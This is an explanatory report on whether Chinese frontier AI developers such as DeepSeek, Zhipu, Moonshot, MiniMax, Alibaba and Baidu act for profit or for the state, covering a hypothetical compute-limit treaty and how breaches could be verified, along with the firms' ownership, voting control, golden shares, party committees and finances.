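# Commercial and state motives of Chinese frontier AI developers

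## Why does it matter whether a Chinese AI company acts for profit or for the state?

China's frontier AI developers are the Chinese companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level available. They compete for customers, investors and staff as other businesses do. Many also take state capital, and all of them answer to a ruling party that treats advanced AI as a matter of national security. Other governments care about this mixture largely because the Chinese state would sign an international agreement on AI, but companies would do most of the training.

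Suppose that China, the United States and some other countries have agreed to limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a single model. (No such limit exists as of December 2026.) Inspectors checking a data centre's logs find that a private Chinese developer went well over the limit. The company calls this an accounting error, and officials in Beijing say they knew nothing about it. The other governments now have to decide whether the state was behind the breach. If the company acted alone, the obvious response is to give Beijing the evidence and ask for punishment, but if Beijing was behind it, sharing the evidence would mostly show Beijing how the breach was detected.

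### Two kinds of defection

Defection means breaking or evading an agreed limit. It is profit-driven when the aim is revenue, market share or investment, and security-driven when the aim is military or strategic advantage, or when leaders fear that a rival will gain that advantage first. The motive affects what treaty partners can expect to see and how they could usefully respond.

| | Profit-driven defection | Security-driven defection |
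|---|---|---|
| Who knows | A few managers and engineers, perhaps a cloud provider or a friendly local official | Senior central officials and the managers who work for them |
| How well hidden | With a company's means, and from Beijing as well as from foreigners | With a state's means, including secrecy law and the security services |
| What deters it | Fines, prosecution, loss of licences, chips or foreign markets | The prospect that other governments retaliate or drop their own restraint |
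| What reassures | Evidence that competitors are keeping to the limit | Evidence that rival governments and armed forces are keeping to it |

These are predictions from incentives. No government has yet caught anyone breaking an AI treaty, so there is no record to check them against.

The technical literature is most useful on concealment, and it leans towards breaches driven by state security. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examined how countries such as the United States and China could check on each other, and assumed a violator with a state's resources. They expect such a violator to split one large training run across many modest sites, so inspectors might have to watch even fairly small data centres. A company can do the same, but every extra site adds technicians, landlords and invoices that its own government can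 investigate. An employee can also report the company's breach to the regulator, which the company has deceived too, whereas reporting a state-run breach would mean exposing a state secret. Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective, but that seems more likely to hold for a company's breach than for a state's.

A company also has to make money from its model, usually by selling access, which lets outsiders test the model and detect a sudden jump in ability. A military or intelligence user can keep the model off the market. But a jump in a commercial model is weaker evidence than it seems, because the developer can attribute it to better training methods, and Chinese developers have earned a reputation for those.

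A company can weigh the expected revenue from a breach against the size of the penalty and the chance of getting caught, so a large enough fine can deter it. A fine has little effect if the state ordered the breach and can quietly refund the money. The penalty then has to fall on something that national leaders value. Reassurance can calm leaders who break a ceiling because they fear that a rival is already breaking it, but it does nothing for leaders who simply want to be ahead.

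Some violations are hard to classify because they involve both motives. A developer may exceed a treaty's limits for commercial reasons, and a ministry may then find out and keep quiet because the model is useful. The violation now also has a security motive, though the developer is doing nothing different. Misjudging the motive is harmful in either direction. Treaty partners who blame the state for a company's greed may wreck an agreement that Beijing was willing to enforce. If they instead blame the company for a state programme, they will spend months waiting for the state to investigate itself.

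### The companies

China has many possible defectors. In the commentary *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models and describes them as competing as hard with one another as with foreign rivals. Nine of these companies matter most here.

- Baidu runs China's best-known search engine. It long argued for keeping models proprietary, then released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025.
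- Alibaba is an e-commerce and cloud computing group. Its Qwen models became the most downloaded language-model family on the sharing platform Hugging Face in September 2025.
- Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and a large games business, and it maintains its own models.
- ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, also makes Seedance, a leading video generator.
- Zhipu, which trades as Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models.
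- DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a quantitative hedge fund. The release of its R1 model in January 2025 set off the largest one-day loss in value that any company, in this case the chip designer Nvidia, had suffered in US stock market history.
- Moonshot is a startup that makes the Kimi models.
- MiniMax is a Shanghai startup with a consumer business in video generation and companion chatbots.
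- StepFun, also in Shanghai, is a younger startup that a former Microsoft executive founded in 2023.

Most Chinese frontier developers publish at least some open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) found more than a dozen Chinese organisations doing so. Alibaba has its own cloud and can maintain a range of models, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have less computing power and each concentrate on a single flagship. One of these smaller firms would be risking much of the company on a training run far above an agreed ceiling.

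### How close they are to the frontier

American models still lead in late 2026, but the size of the lead depends on the measure. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task, so the American model's odds were roughly twelve times better. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind.

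A similar thing happened when the independent tester Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October 2026 and moved most of it to private questions or held-out answers. The best open-weight model had trailed the leader by 3 points on the old version, but Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a gap of 12 on the new one, with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The best models from DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 32. The published gap is between open-weight and closed models, not exactly between China and the United States, but American models also took the top six places overall. Kimi came first on one of the nine tests, a set of computer terminal tasks. Three weeks later the lead had grown again, with figures in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) putting GPT-6.2 Astra at about 62 and Claude Fable 5.2 higher.

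For security-driven defection, a model's skill at cyberattack matters more than its general average, and in July the earlier Kimi K3 was far behind the top US models in that skill. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that it scored 32.2 per cent in a joint British and American test, where the top US models averaged 76.2 per cent.

Other estimates make the gap sound much smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as summarised by Caixin Global (2026), put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3 per cent in October. Part of the conflict comes from the units. In a separate comparison of open-weight and closed models, Epoch AI equates a gap of 8 points with about four months, and strong models from the end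 of 2025 score around 150 on the same index, so a difference of about 5 per cent can represent four months of work. The private tests deserve more weight because developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen, and these tests suggest a lag of most of a year. With that lag, a ceiling near the frontier would soon constrain Chinese developers, and both their managers and their government would have a reason to want to exceed it.

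### US chip export controls

Limited access to chips is one cause of the lag. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI training chips and the machines that make them. The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, says the early effect was modest because Chinese buyers had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. Chinese companies could also still rent time on advanced processors in other countries, even though they could not legally buy them, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

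On 16 November 2026, the US government moved to restrict the renting of overseas data centre capacity. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that the new rule requires overseas data centres serving companies in China and certain other countries to identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face extra licensing requirements.

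Many developers have adapted by using a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. This saves computing power in both training and use. Some have turned to domestic chips. Gul reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips.

If the overshooting developer rented its chips in Malaysia, officials in Beijing may really not have known about the run, while the data centre's operator, and now perhaps the US government, would have a customer's name on file. A run on Chinese chips inside China would leave records that only Chinese authorities could easily demand.

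### The party-state

"Beijing" is shorthand for a system with many agencies and levels, whose goals sometimes differ. The Chinese Communist Party stands above the government. It sets the direction and chooses the senior officials, while ministries, provinces and cities carry out the work. Together, the party and government form a single system of rule called the party-state.

Three central bodies have led AI policy in turn, according to the Carnegie Endowment's history. The Ministry of Science and Technology led after the national AI plan of 2017, when the priority was growth. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which originally oversaw internet content, dominated from 2020 to 2022. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, gained influence after ChatGPT appeared and the economy weakened. The agencies' powers overlap, and seven agencies signed the 2023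 rules on generative AI, in an order that reflected their rank. Companies also influenced those rules. The first draft required all training data to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. The final text was softer after scholars objected in public and Baidu and others lobbied in private.

Local governments have their own interests. They have competed to become AI hubs by building research parks and paying subsidies, and by 2023 many were too deep in debt to pay salaries. A city in that position has an obvious reason not to scrutinize a successful local developer. It could also know of a breach that no minister knew about, in which case "the state knew" would be true of the city but not of the central government.

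The Carnegie Endowment also finds that Chinese leaders loosen control over technology companies when they feel behind and tighten it when they feel strong. If this cycle continues, the same overstep by a company might bring a crackdown in one year and little response in another.

### Motive, control and responsibility

Arguments about Chinese companies often confuse three questions: why a company acted, whether officials could have made it act differently, and whether China is responsible for the act under the agreement.

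State control over a company, the company's motives and its ownership are separate matters, and evidence on one is weak evidence on the others. Between 2020 and 2022, Chinese authorities halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and fined Alibaba itself $2.8 billion, and state entities took board seats at some technology companies. These actions are strong evidence that the state can discipline a large company, but they do not show that Alibaba trains its models for the state's purposes. A company that needed such discipline was presumably pursuing its own purposes. Managers may also serve a national goal without being ordered to, out of conviction or in the hope of favour. State ownership is ambiguous evidence of motive, since a state investor may want influence or only a return.

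Legal responsibility, or attribution, follows separate rules. In general international law, a state answers for its own organs and for private parties that act on its instructions or under its direction or control. A company's purely private breach is not automatically the state's. A treaty can close that gap by obliging each government to make its companies comply. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty does roughly this by making states responsible for what their private companies do in space. Under similar wording for AI, China would be responsible to its partners for the overshooting developer even if no official had known and the company had acted only for profit. The partners would still need to work out the motive to judge whether Beijing's promise to punish the company is credible.

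## Who owns and controls China's leading AI companies?

If Beijing promises to stop a company from training an oversized model, other governments will want to know what control it has over that company. They can start with share registers, many of which are public, but these mainly record who has a financial claim on the company, and those shareholders do not always make its decisions.

### Stakes, votes and influence

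An economic stake is a claim on a company's profits and on the proceeds of a sale. Voting power is the ability to choose directors and approve major changes such as mergers. In a simple company, a shareholder with a 10 per cent economic stake also has 10 per cent of the votes. A founder can separate the two by issuing shares with extra votes, or by having investors put their money into a partnership whose manager casts all the votes.

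Informal influence is the ability to sway a company's managers without having the votes to overrule them. A regulator that grants licences, a supplier of scarce chips, a large customer or a party secretary might have it. Such influence leaves few records, so outsiders mostly have to infer it.

If a developer's training run exceeds a treaty's limit, a shareholder who can replace the chief executive could have stopped the run, while one with only an economic stake could have complained or tried to sell.

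### Tracing a shareholder to its owners

The main figures on the start-ups come from WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026). WireScreen, which maps Chinese corporate records, traced the shareholders of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun as of 6 August 2026. It mostly used look-through ownership, which follows each stake through intermediate funds and companies to its ultimate owner.

The arithmetic is multiplication along a chain. Here is an example with invented numbers:

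1. Fund A owns 20 per cent of an AI company.
2. Fund B, a state investment fund, supplied half of Fund A's money, so its look-through stake in the AI company is 20% × 50% = 10%.
3. A city finance bureau supplied 60 per cent of Fund B's money, so its stake is 10% × 60% = 6%.
4. The bureau also supplied a tenth of the money in Fund C, which owns 5 per cent of the AI company. That adds 5% × 10% = 0.5%.
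5. The bureau's total look-through stake is 6.5 per cent, although its name is nowhere on the AI company's register.

The bureau may still have no votes, because the managers of Fund A and Fund C would normally vote those shares, and someone who only supplies money to a fund usually cannot tell its manager how to vote. But if the bureau controlled Fund B and Fund B controlled Fund A, the bureau could direct the votes on all 20 per cent, even though its own share would still be 6.5 per cent.

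Chains of ownership can be very long, and the stakes at the end of them tiny. After DeepSeek's first funding round, the luggage maker Korrun disclosed an indirect stake of 0.0114 per cent, according to 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026). Several large state banks also had an indirect interest through a national fund for green development, but that is little reason to think they had any influence over DeepSeek.

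WireScreen says its ownership figures are a snapshot, and that it calculated most of them itself from filed holdings. The figures usually cover only the Chinese operating company, which has the staff and the licences, and leave out any parent company abroad. WireScreen warns that board seats, weighted votes and nominees (people who hold shares on someone else's behalf) can separate ownership from control.

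One of WireScreen's own findings may illustrate the nominee problem. It attributes 1.7 and 1.0 per cent of DeepSeek to two of Tencent's founders, Pony Ma and Xu Chenye, and treats this as personal exposure. Together these stakes come to 2.7 per cent, close to Tencent's corporate stake of about 2.8 per cent at the time. More likely, the founders are the registered owners of Tencent's investment vehicles, and WireScreen has found the same stake under their names.

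### Four of the start-ups

The table gives WireScreen's figures for August 2026. DeepSeek has since raised more money.

| Company | Founders' stake | Votes | State stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 81.6% (Liang Wenfeng) | Liang | 0.28%, held directly |
| Moonshot | 51.8% (Yang Zhilin) | No published figure for the whole group | 18.1%, all indirect |
| Zhipu | 30.2% (eight shareholders acting together) | The same eight are the controlling group | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |
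| MiniMax | 22.7% (Yan Junjie) | Yan, with 72.1% of votes at listing | No figure |
| StepFun | 99% on an outdated register | Unclear until a new register appears | State-backed, no figure |

**Moonshot**'s Beijing company has thirteen direct shareholders. None is a government body, but WireScreen found eighteen government bodies that hold stakes through them. The national pension fund has the largest stake, at 7.4 per cent, followed by Shenzhen's finance bureau at 2.7 per cent. The smallest stakes are around 0.1 per cent. WireScreen counts state enterprises (4.5 per cent) and guidance funds (3.6 per cent) separately. Guidance funds are government-backed and steer public and private money into favoured industries.

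The 18.1 per cent strongly suggests that public money helped to pay for Moonshot, but it is weak evidence that the state runs the company. A pension fund presumably wants a return. A district office and a national ministry may want different things, and neither votes the shares directly. Moonshot also has a parent company abroad, with its own shareholders. Reports without company confirmation put Alibaba's stake in Moonshot anywhere from the mid-teens to 36 per cent, so Alibaba may have a larger claim on the business than all eighteen government bodies together.

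**Zhipu**'s ownership is easier to establish, because the company listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and its prospectus gives the main stakes. Eight shareholders who have agreed to act together control the company with 30.2 per cent. Government bodies and Tsinghua University, a public institution, together hold 8.4 per cent. Tsinghua's influence probably exceeds its 3.5 per cent stake, since Zhipu began there and Tsinghua professors sit on the government's AI advisory bodies.

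Yan Junjie controls **MiniMax** with less than a quarter of its shares because those shares carry extra votes. Alibaba, the largest outside shareholder at 12.6 per cent, could not outvote Yan even if every other investor sided with it.

**StepFun** is the hardest to judge. Shanghai state investment vehicles and the insurer China Life joined its January 2026 funding round, but the company then changed its legal form, and WireScreen was still waiting for the new register. The city of Shanghai's stake could be substantial or very small.

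Tencent has invested in all five start-ups and Alibaba in three, although both also train competing models. Such investors may want more than a financial return, since they can also sell the start-ups cloud services or use their models in their own apps. This gives Tencent some informal influence even where it has no vote, as at DeepSeek.

### How a 0.28 per cent stake became DeepSeek's only outside vote

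DeepSeek took no outside investment until 2026, relying entirely on Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer. In June 2026 it closed a first round of about 51 billion yuan (more than $7 billion). *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that Liang personally put in around 20 billion yuan. Tencent invested about 10 billion, the battery maker CATL about 5 billion, and a national AI fund about 1 billion. Other investors included the internet companies JD.com and NetEase.

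Jiang's source valued DeepSeek at about 400 billion yuan after the round, while *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) gave a range of $52 billion to $59 billion. The register fits the low end, because a 0.28 per cent stake for just under 1 billion yuan implies a value of about 350 billion yuan.

In DeepSeek's first funding round, every outside investor except the national AI fund had to put its money into an entity that Liang controlled, give up its vote and keep its stake for five years unless DeepSeek listed sooner, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which relayed a US news report. In July the company register showed two new shareholders, a partnership called Hangzhou Chengli with 8.52 per cent and the national AI fund with 0.28 per cent, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026).

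Tencent, CATL and the others are limited partners in Hangzhou Chengli. They supply the money and receive the gains, while the general partner, a company 99 per cent owned by Liang, runs the partnership and votes its DeepSeek shares. The national AI fund bought its shares directly, so it is listed on DeepSeek's shareholder register and votes them itself. Tencent had no vote, although its economic stake was about ten times as large as the fund's.

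The fund's vote has almost no effect on decisions. Chinese company law requires a two-thirds majority for major changes such as a merger, so an opponent needs more than a third of the votes to block one. But a direct shareholder has the right to see meeting minutes, board resolutions and financial reports, and a state investor may find that access more useful than the vote. That access could also matter under a treaty, because unusually large spending on computing would appear in the accounts.

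The reason the fund got different terms is not public. DeepSeek may have wanted to show goodwill towards Beijing. Another possible explanation is that some state investors' own rules forbid them to invest through this kind of partnership.

### The October round

DeepSeek began raising money again in July and increased its target twice. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) put the company's value after the second round at about 615.5 billion yuan. DeepSeek has not disclosed the terms, so the October sums below come from press reports.

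| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | About 51 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
| Value afterwards | 320 to 400 billion yuan | About 615.5 billion yuan |
| Largest investors | Liang (20 billion), Tencent (10 billion), CATL (5 billion) | Tencent and CATL (10 billion each) |
| State investors' share of the money | 2% | 27% |
| National AI fund | About 1 billion yuan | About 1 billion yuan |
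| Votes for investors in the partnership | None | None |
| Lock-up | Five years, unless DeepSeek lists sooner | No published terms |

The new state-linked investors are large. China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and the financial firms CITIC Securities and CICC each invested between 2 and 8 billion yuan, according to 智东西. The state-owned chipmaker SMIC also invested.

The round did not change who controls DeepSeek's votes. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郭, 2026) reported that the new investors again entered through a partnership and have no voting rights. The partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, owns 17.265 per cent of DeepSeek. It has the same general partner as the June partnership, according to *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026), so Liang votes its shares too.

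Liang's economic stake fell to about 67.4 per cent, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). Issuing 21 per cent more shares would dilute a stake of 81.6 per cent to that level, so Liang does not appear to have sold any. Liang's share of the votes probably rose, from about 90 per cent before the round to 92 per cent after it, counting the partnerships' shares with Liang's own.

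The national AI fund seems to have bought shares directly again. The Hangzhou Chengyan partnership bought slightly fewer shares than DeepSeek issued, and *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) does not list the fund among the partnership's 31 new partners. At the price the partnership paid, the remaining shares would have cost about 0.98 billion yuan, almost exactly the fund's reported investment. If the fund did buy them, it now owns about 0.39 per cent of DeepSeek.

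Going by the reported sums, state-linked investors as a group now have an economic stake of roughly 5 per cent, up from 0.28 per cent four months earlier, with almost no increase in votes. They also had little bargaining power. 杨 reports that DeepSeek vetted investors and mostly refused to negotiate when they asked for better terms, and that at least one state investor stayed out because its rules did not allow the deal's structure.

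Investors could also influence DeepSeek informally. The company needs chips, data centres and customers, and its new shareholders include companies that can supply all of these. DeepSeek might therefore agree to a request from China Mobile even if no vote required it to, though no public evidence shows that any investor has used its position in this way. 刘 relays reports that DeepSeek plans to apply for a Shanghai listing by the end of 2026. If it does, its prospectus would have to set out the voting arrangements.

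### Baidu, Alibaba and companies registered abroad

WireScreen left out the established technology groups, so there are no matching look-through figures for Baidu or Alibaba. Each sells shares to the public through its own parent company in the Cayman Islands. Baidu listed in New York in 2005 and Alibaba in 2014, and both later added Hong Kong listings.

The structure exists because China limits foreign ownership of many internet businesses, and a Cayman company counts as foreign. The groups therefore keep the restricted licences in Chinese companies that Chinese citizens, often founders or senior managers, own on paper. These owners sign contracts that give the profits and control to a subsidiary of the Cayman parent. Lawyers call the licence-holding company a variable interest entity. Someone who buys an Alibaba share in New York owns part of the Cayman parent, which is tied to the licensed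 companies only by contracts.

Insiders control both Baidu and Alibaba, though foreign funds own much of the stock. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, has shares with ten votes each, and recent annual reports have shown him with a majority of the votes on less than a quarter of the shares. Alibaba's shares carry one vote each, but a partnership of its senior managers has the right to nominate a majority of the board.

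The contracts also give Beijing leverage that does not depend on owning shares. Both groups warn investors that Chinese authorities could find the arrangements unlawful, which would put the licensed businesses at risk. Regulators have tolerated them for more than two decades but have become less accepting of them at newer companies. WireScreen reports that StepFun dismantled its offshore structure in April 2026 under regulatory pressure, and that Moonshot may do the same before it lists. Of the five start-ups, only MiniMax is set to keep an offshore parent. Ownership held in China is easier for Chinese regulators to supervise and for outsiders to trace in Chinese records.

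### Golden shares

A golden share is a small state shareholding with special rights, such as a board seat or a veto. In Chinese internet companies it is typically 1 per cent of a subsidiary that has important licences. The rights are in the company's articles or in a shareholder agreement, so on a register the share looks like any other minor stake, and a look-through calculation would count it as 1 per cent or less.

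The social media company Weibo has given one of the clearest descriptions of the rights that can come with a small state stake. In 2020 a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of Weibo's main Chinese operating company. According to Weibo's annual reports, the investor may appoint a director and veto certain decisions about content and some future fundraising. The fundraising veto is notable because AI developers depend on raising money.

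ByteDance sold 1 per cent of its main Chinese subsidiary to a state-backed investor in 2021, and an official with a background at the internet regulator took one of three board seats. The company says Chinese rules required the stake for its news and information licences, and that the stake does not affect its business abroad. In 2023 a fund linked to the same regulator took 1 per cent of an Alibaba media subsidiary, which was separate from the business that builds the Qwen models.

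These cases are good evidence that the state uses golden shares to supervise what people can read and watch, but much weaker evidence about its role in AI development. Board minutes are private, and there is no known public record of a golden-share director approving or blocking the training of a model. The national AI fund's stake in DeepSeek resembles a golden share in size, but published accounts mention only a vote, not a veto or a board seat.

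### Party committees

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation wherever an employer has at least three party members, and company law requires firms to provide the conditions for its activities. Any large technology company will therefore have one. Its formal role depends on who owns the company. In a state-owned enterprise such as China Mobile, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board takes them. In a private company, the constitution gives it the looser task of promoting party policy, seeing that the company obeys the law and leading groups such as the trade union.

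The top managers of AI companies need not be party members. WireScreen looked at a February 2025 list of 52 leading figures in Chinese AI and found seven party members, of whom one was a chief executive and the rest were officials and laboratory directors. The count may miss people who keep their membership private, but it suggests that the party does not depend on having members running AI companies.

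ByteDance offers some evidence of how the party's role in a company can grow. In April 2018 regulators shut down its popular joke app for vulgar content. The next day ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, published an apology, promising to strengthen party-building in the company and to expand its team of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The company's party secretary at the time was also a vice-president. But the pressure for these changes came from the regulators, and nothing public shows that the company's party committee had forced a decision before then.

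There is even less evidence about the start-ups. Public accounts of party work in private technology companies mostly describe study sessions, recruitment and content rules. They do not show whether a party secretary at DeepSeek or Moonshot would hear about a large training run in advance, or could stop one.

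## What commercial pressures do the companies face?

AI companies have to keep paying for chips and engineers, whatever influence state investors and party committees have. Zhipu and MiniMax, which both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, are growing very fast, but their published accounts show losses of more than twice their revenue.

### Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu and MiniMax sell access to their models mainly through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sends text to the model over the internet, and the customer pays for each token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. AIX财经's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) covers Zhipu's results for the first half of 2026, and 卜's *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%* covers MiniMax's results for the same period.

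| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 954 million yuan (about $140 million) | $117 million |
| Growth on a year earlier | 400% | 283% |
| Gross margin (share of revenue left after direct costs) | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | 2.13 billion yuan | $297 million |
| Net loss | 2.07 billion yuan | $358 million |
| Adjusted loss | 1.96 billion yuan | $293 million |

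Both companies were already making heavy losses in 2024. According to their prospectuses, Zhipu lost almost 3 billion yuan that year on revenue of 312 million, and MiniMax lost $465 million on revenue of about $30 million. Their net losses shrank slightly in 2026, but only because of items such as changes in the book value of financial instruments. Adjusted losses, which exclude these items, grew by 12 per cent at Zhipu and 111 per cent at MiniMax.

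Research spending is the main reason Zhipu loses money. The company keeps about a quarter of its API revenue after paying for computing and other direct costs. At that margin, it would need roughly 8.7 billion yuan of API revenue in half a year to cover its research spending alone, and it had 825 million. Sales have since grown faster. Zhipu's management put August's revenue at an annual rate of $1.6 billion, or about 900 million yuan for the month, which is nearly as much as its total revenue for the first half. Six months at that rate would still leave Zhipu well short, even if research spending stopped growing. That spending rose by a third in the past year.

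Investors have been willing to cover the gap. Zhipu's shares closed at HK$1,195 on 31 August, ten times their issue price, though down about 60 per cent from their June peak. Investors who pay that price are counting on years of fast growth, and Zhipu attributes its recent growth to better models. In mid-June it released GLM-5.2, which is stronger at programming and long tasks. A programming assistant reads files, runs code and tries again when something fails, so one job can use far more tokens than a chat. Zhipu therefore has a clear commercial reason to want a more capable model as soon as possible, even without state encouragement.

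### Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek

Alibaba can pay for its models from other businesses, most relevantly renting out computing power. Its cloud division had revenue of 61 billion yuan in the quarter to September 2026, up 53 per cent, according to 证券时报's *股价巨震，阿里业绩出炉，AI、算力业务爆发* (2026). AI-related products brought in 17.9 billion yuan, about nineteen times what Zhipu earned in half a year. The division's adjusted profit margin of 14.5 per cent implies a profit of almost 9 billion yuan. Alibaba's AI laboratory and apps, which it reports separately, had revenue of only 4.4 billion yuan, and SmartArena's *Alibaba zvýšila štvrťročné tržby o 10 %, cloud o 53 %* (2026) reported that the loss on AI applications grew. The Qwen models therefore seem to be worth more to Alibaba for attracting cloud customers than as products.

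The cloud business is expensive to expand. Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan on infrastructure in the quarter (Куликова, 2026, *Выручка Alibaba превысила $40 млрд в III квартале 2026 года*), more than five times the cloud division's profit. Free cash flow, the cash left after such investment, was minus 34.5 billion yuan. Alibaba can bear this because its shopping business is profitable, but it could not bear an expensive data centre standing half empty, so it has a strong interest in getting customers to use more computing.

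Baidu's advertising revenue fell from 15.3 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025 to 11.9 billion a year later, according to 中国商报's *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026), while monthly users of its main app fell from 708 million to 604 million. Revenue from cloud infrastructure nearly doubled, to 8.2 billion yuan, which roughly made up for the lost advertising revenue but not for the lost profit. The gross margin of Baidu's main business, which excludes the video service iQiyi, fell from 47.3 per cent to 39.4 per cent, according to its third-quarter results. Each extra unit of cloud computing needs chips, buildings and electricity, while an extra search advertisement costs Baidu very little.

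Part of the damage to Baidu's advertising business comes from its own AI. 快马财媒's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026) points out that when a model puts a finished answer at the top of the page, fewer people click on the advertisements below it. Baidu says it is deliberately putting users' experience ahead of short-term income, and it also blames a weak economy and tougher competition. It has little choice but to offer AI answers, because people who want direct answers can get them from ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, which had 419 million monthly users in September.

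Zhipu used to earn most of its money by installing models on the servers of enterprises and public bodies. Such projects made up 84.8 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2025, but only 13.5 per cent a year later. Zhipu has in effect replaced a small, high-margin business with a much larger, low-margin one. This also changes who it has to please. A company that depends on a few institutional projects has to stay on good terms with those institutions, some of them governmental, whereas developers buying tokens mostly care about quality and price. But Zhipu may still depend on a handful of customers, since daily use by its ten largest grew 98-fold between January and August. Public bodies can also buy through an API.

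DeepSeek long had no need to please customers or outside investors, because its founder's hedge fund, High-Flyer, funded it. It does not publish accounts, and it is unknown whether the company as a whole has ever made money. In March 2025 it estimated that its computing cost about $87,000 on a single day, and that it would have earned about $562,000 that day if every user had paid the full price for its R1 model. DeepSeek said its actual revenue was far lower because its website and app were free. The estimate also left out the cost of training, but it suggests that running an efficient model can be profitable at low prices. DeepSeek has now taken outside money and reportedly plans to list its shares, so it may soon face the same questions from shareholders that Zhipu does.

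### How price competition works

A model costs a great deal to train and much less to run. Once it is trained, a provider with idle chips makes money on any request priced above the cost of answering it, so it has a reason to undercut its rivals. Customers can switch easily because many providers accept requests in the same format. If a model's weights are public, a cloud company that spent nothing on training can also host it and charge only for the computing.

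DeepSeek set off a price war in May 2024 when it offered its V2 model at 1 yuan per million input tokens. ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu responded within weeks. Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97 per cent, and Baidu made two lighter models free. In July, Liang Wenfeng said that the reaction had been a surprise and that DeepSeek had simply set its price slightly above its costs. The large groups can keep prices low for longer than a start-up because they can use a model to advertise their cloud services or keep people in their apps.

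Prices have moved in both directions in 2026. The average price of Zhipu's API roughly doubled between the start of the year and August, while the computing cost of each token fell by 80 per cent. AIX财经 warns that list prices did not double, since customers may have moved to better models or harder tasks. In August Zhipu also released GLM-5.3-Flash, at about a tenth of the price of GLM-5.3, for customers who need many cheap answers. 刘 (2026) reports in *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* that MiniMax wants its M3.1 model to run at about a third of what M3 cost at launch, and then to pass on savings to attract more users.

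The market seems to have split. For routine work, customers choose the cheapest model, so a developer can earn a margin only by having lower costs than its rivals. For difficult programming, customers will pay more, but only for a model that can finish the job. Developers near the frontier have an advantage in this second market, so a ceiling on training would hurt a company most there.

### Why overseas customers are valuable

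MiniMax earned 60.8 per cent of its revenue outside mainland China in the first half of 2026. 卜 notes that people abroad are generally more used to paying for subscriptions. In China, MiniMax competes for users with free chatbots from ByteDance, DeepSeek and others. Abroad, Chinese models are often compared with expensive American ones, and The Standard's *Chinas MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half* describes MiniMax and DeepSeek as presenting themselves as cheaper alternatives. A Chinese provider can undercut an American one and still charge more than it could at home.

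This inference about profit relies on revenue figures, and MiniMax's home market is catching up. Revenue in mainland China grew more than fivefold in a year, compared with a little over threefold elsewhere, so the overseas share fell from about 72 per cent. But a loss-making company would struggle to replace $71 million of foreign sales in half a year. MiniMax therefore has a lot to lose if foreign governments shut it out in response to a treaty violation, or if the limits on model exports proposed in China take effect. A developer that sells mostly at home has less reason to fear either.

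### Giving models away

A company that publishes a model's weights gives away the result of its research spending. It can still make money, because developers who build on the free model may later pay the company to host it, adapt it or supply a stronger version. Meinhardt and colleagues found that in late 2025 Chinese developers, like Western ones, relied on this kind of indirect income, and that it was uncertain how lucrative it would be.

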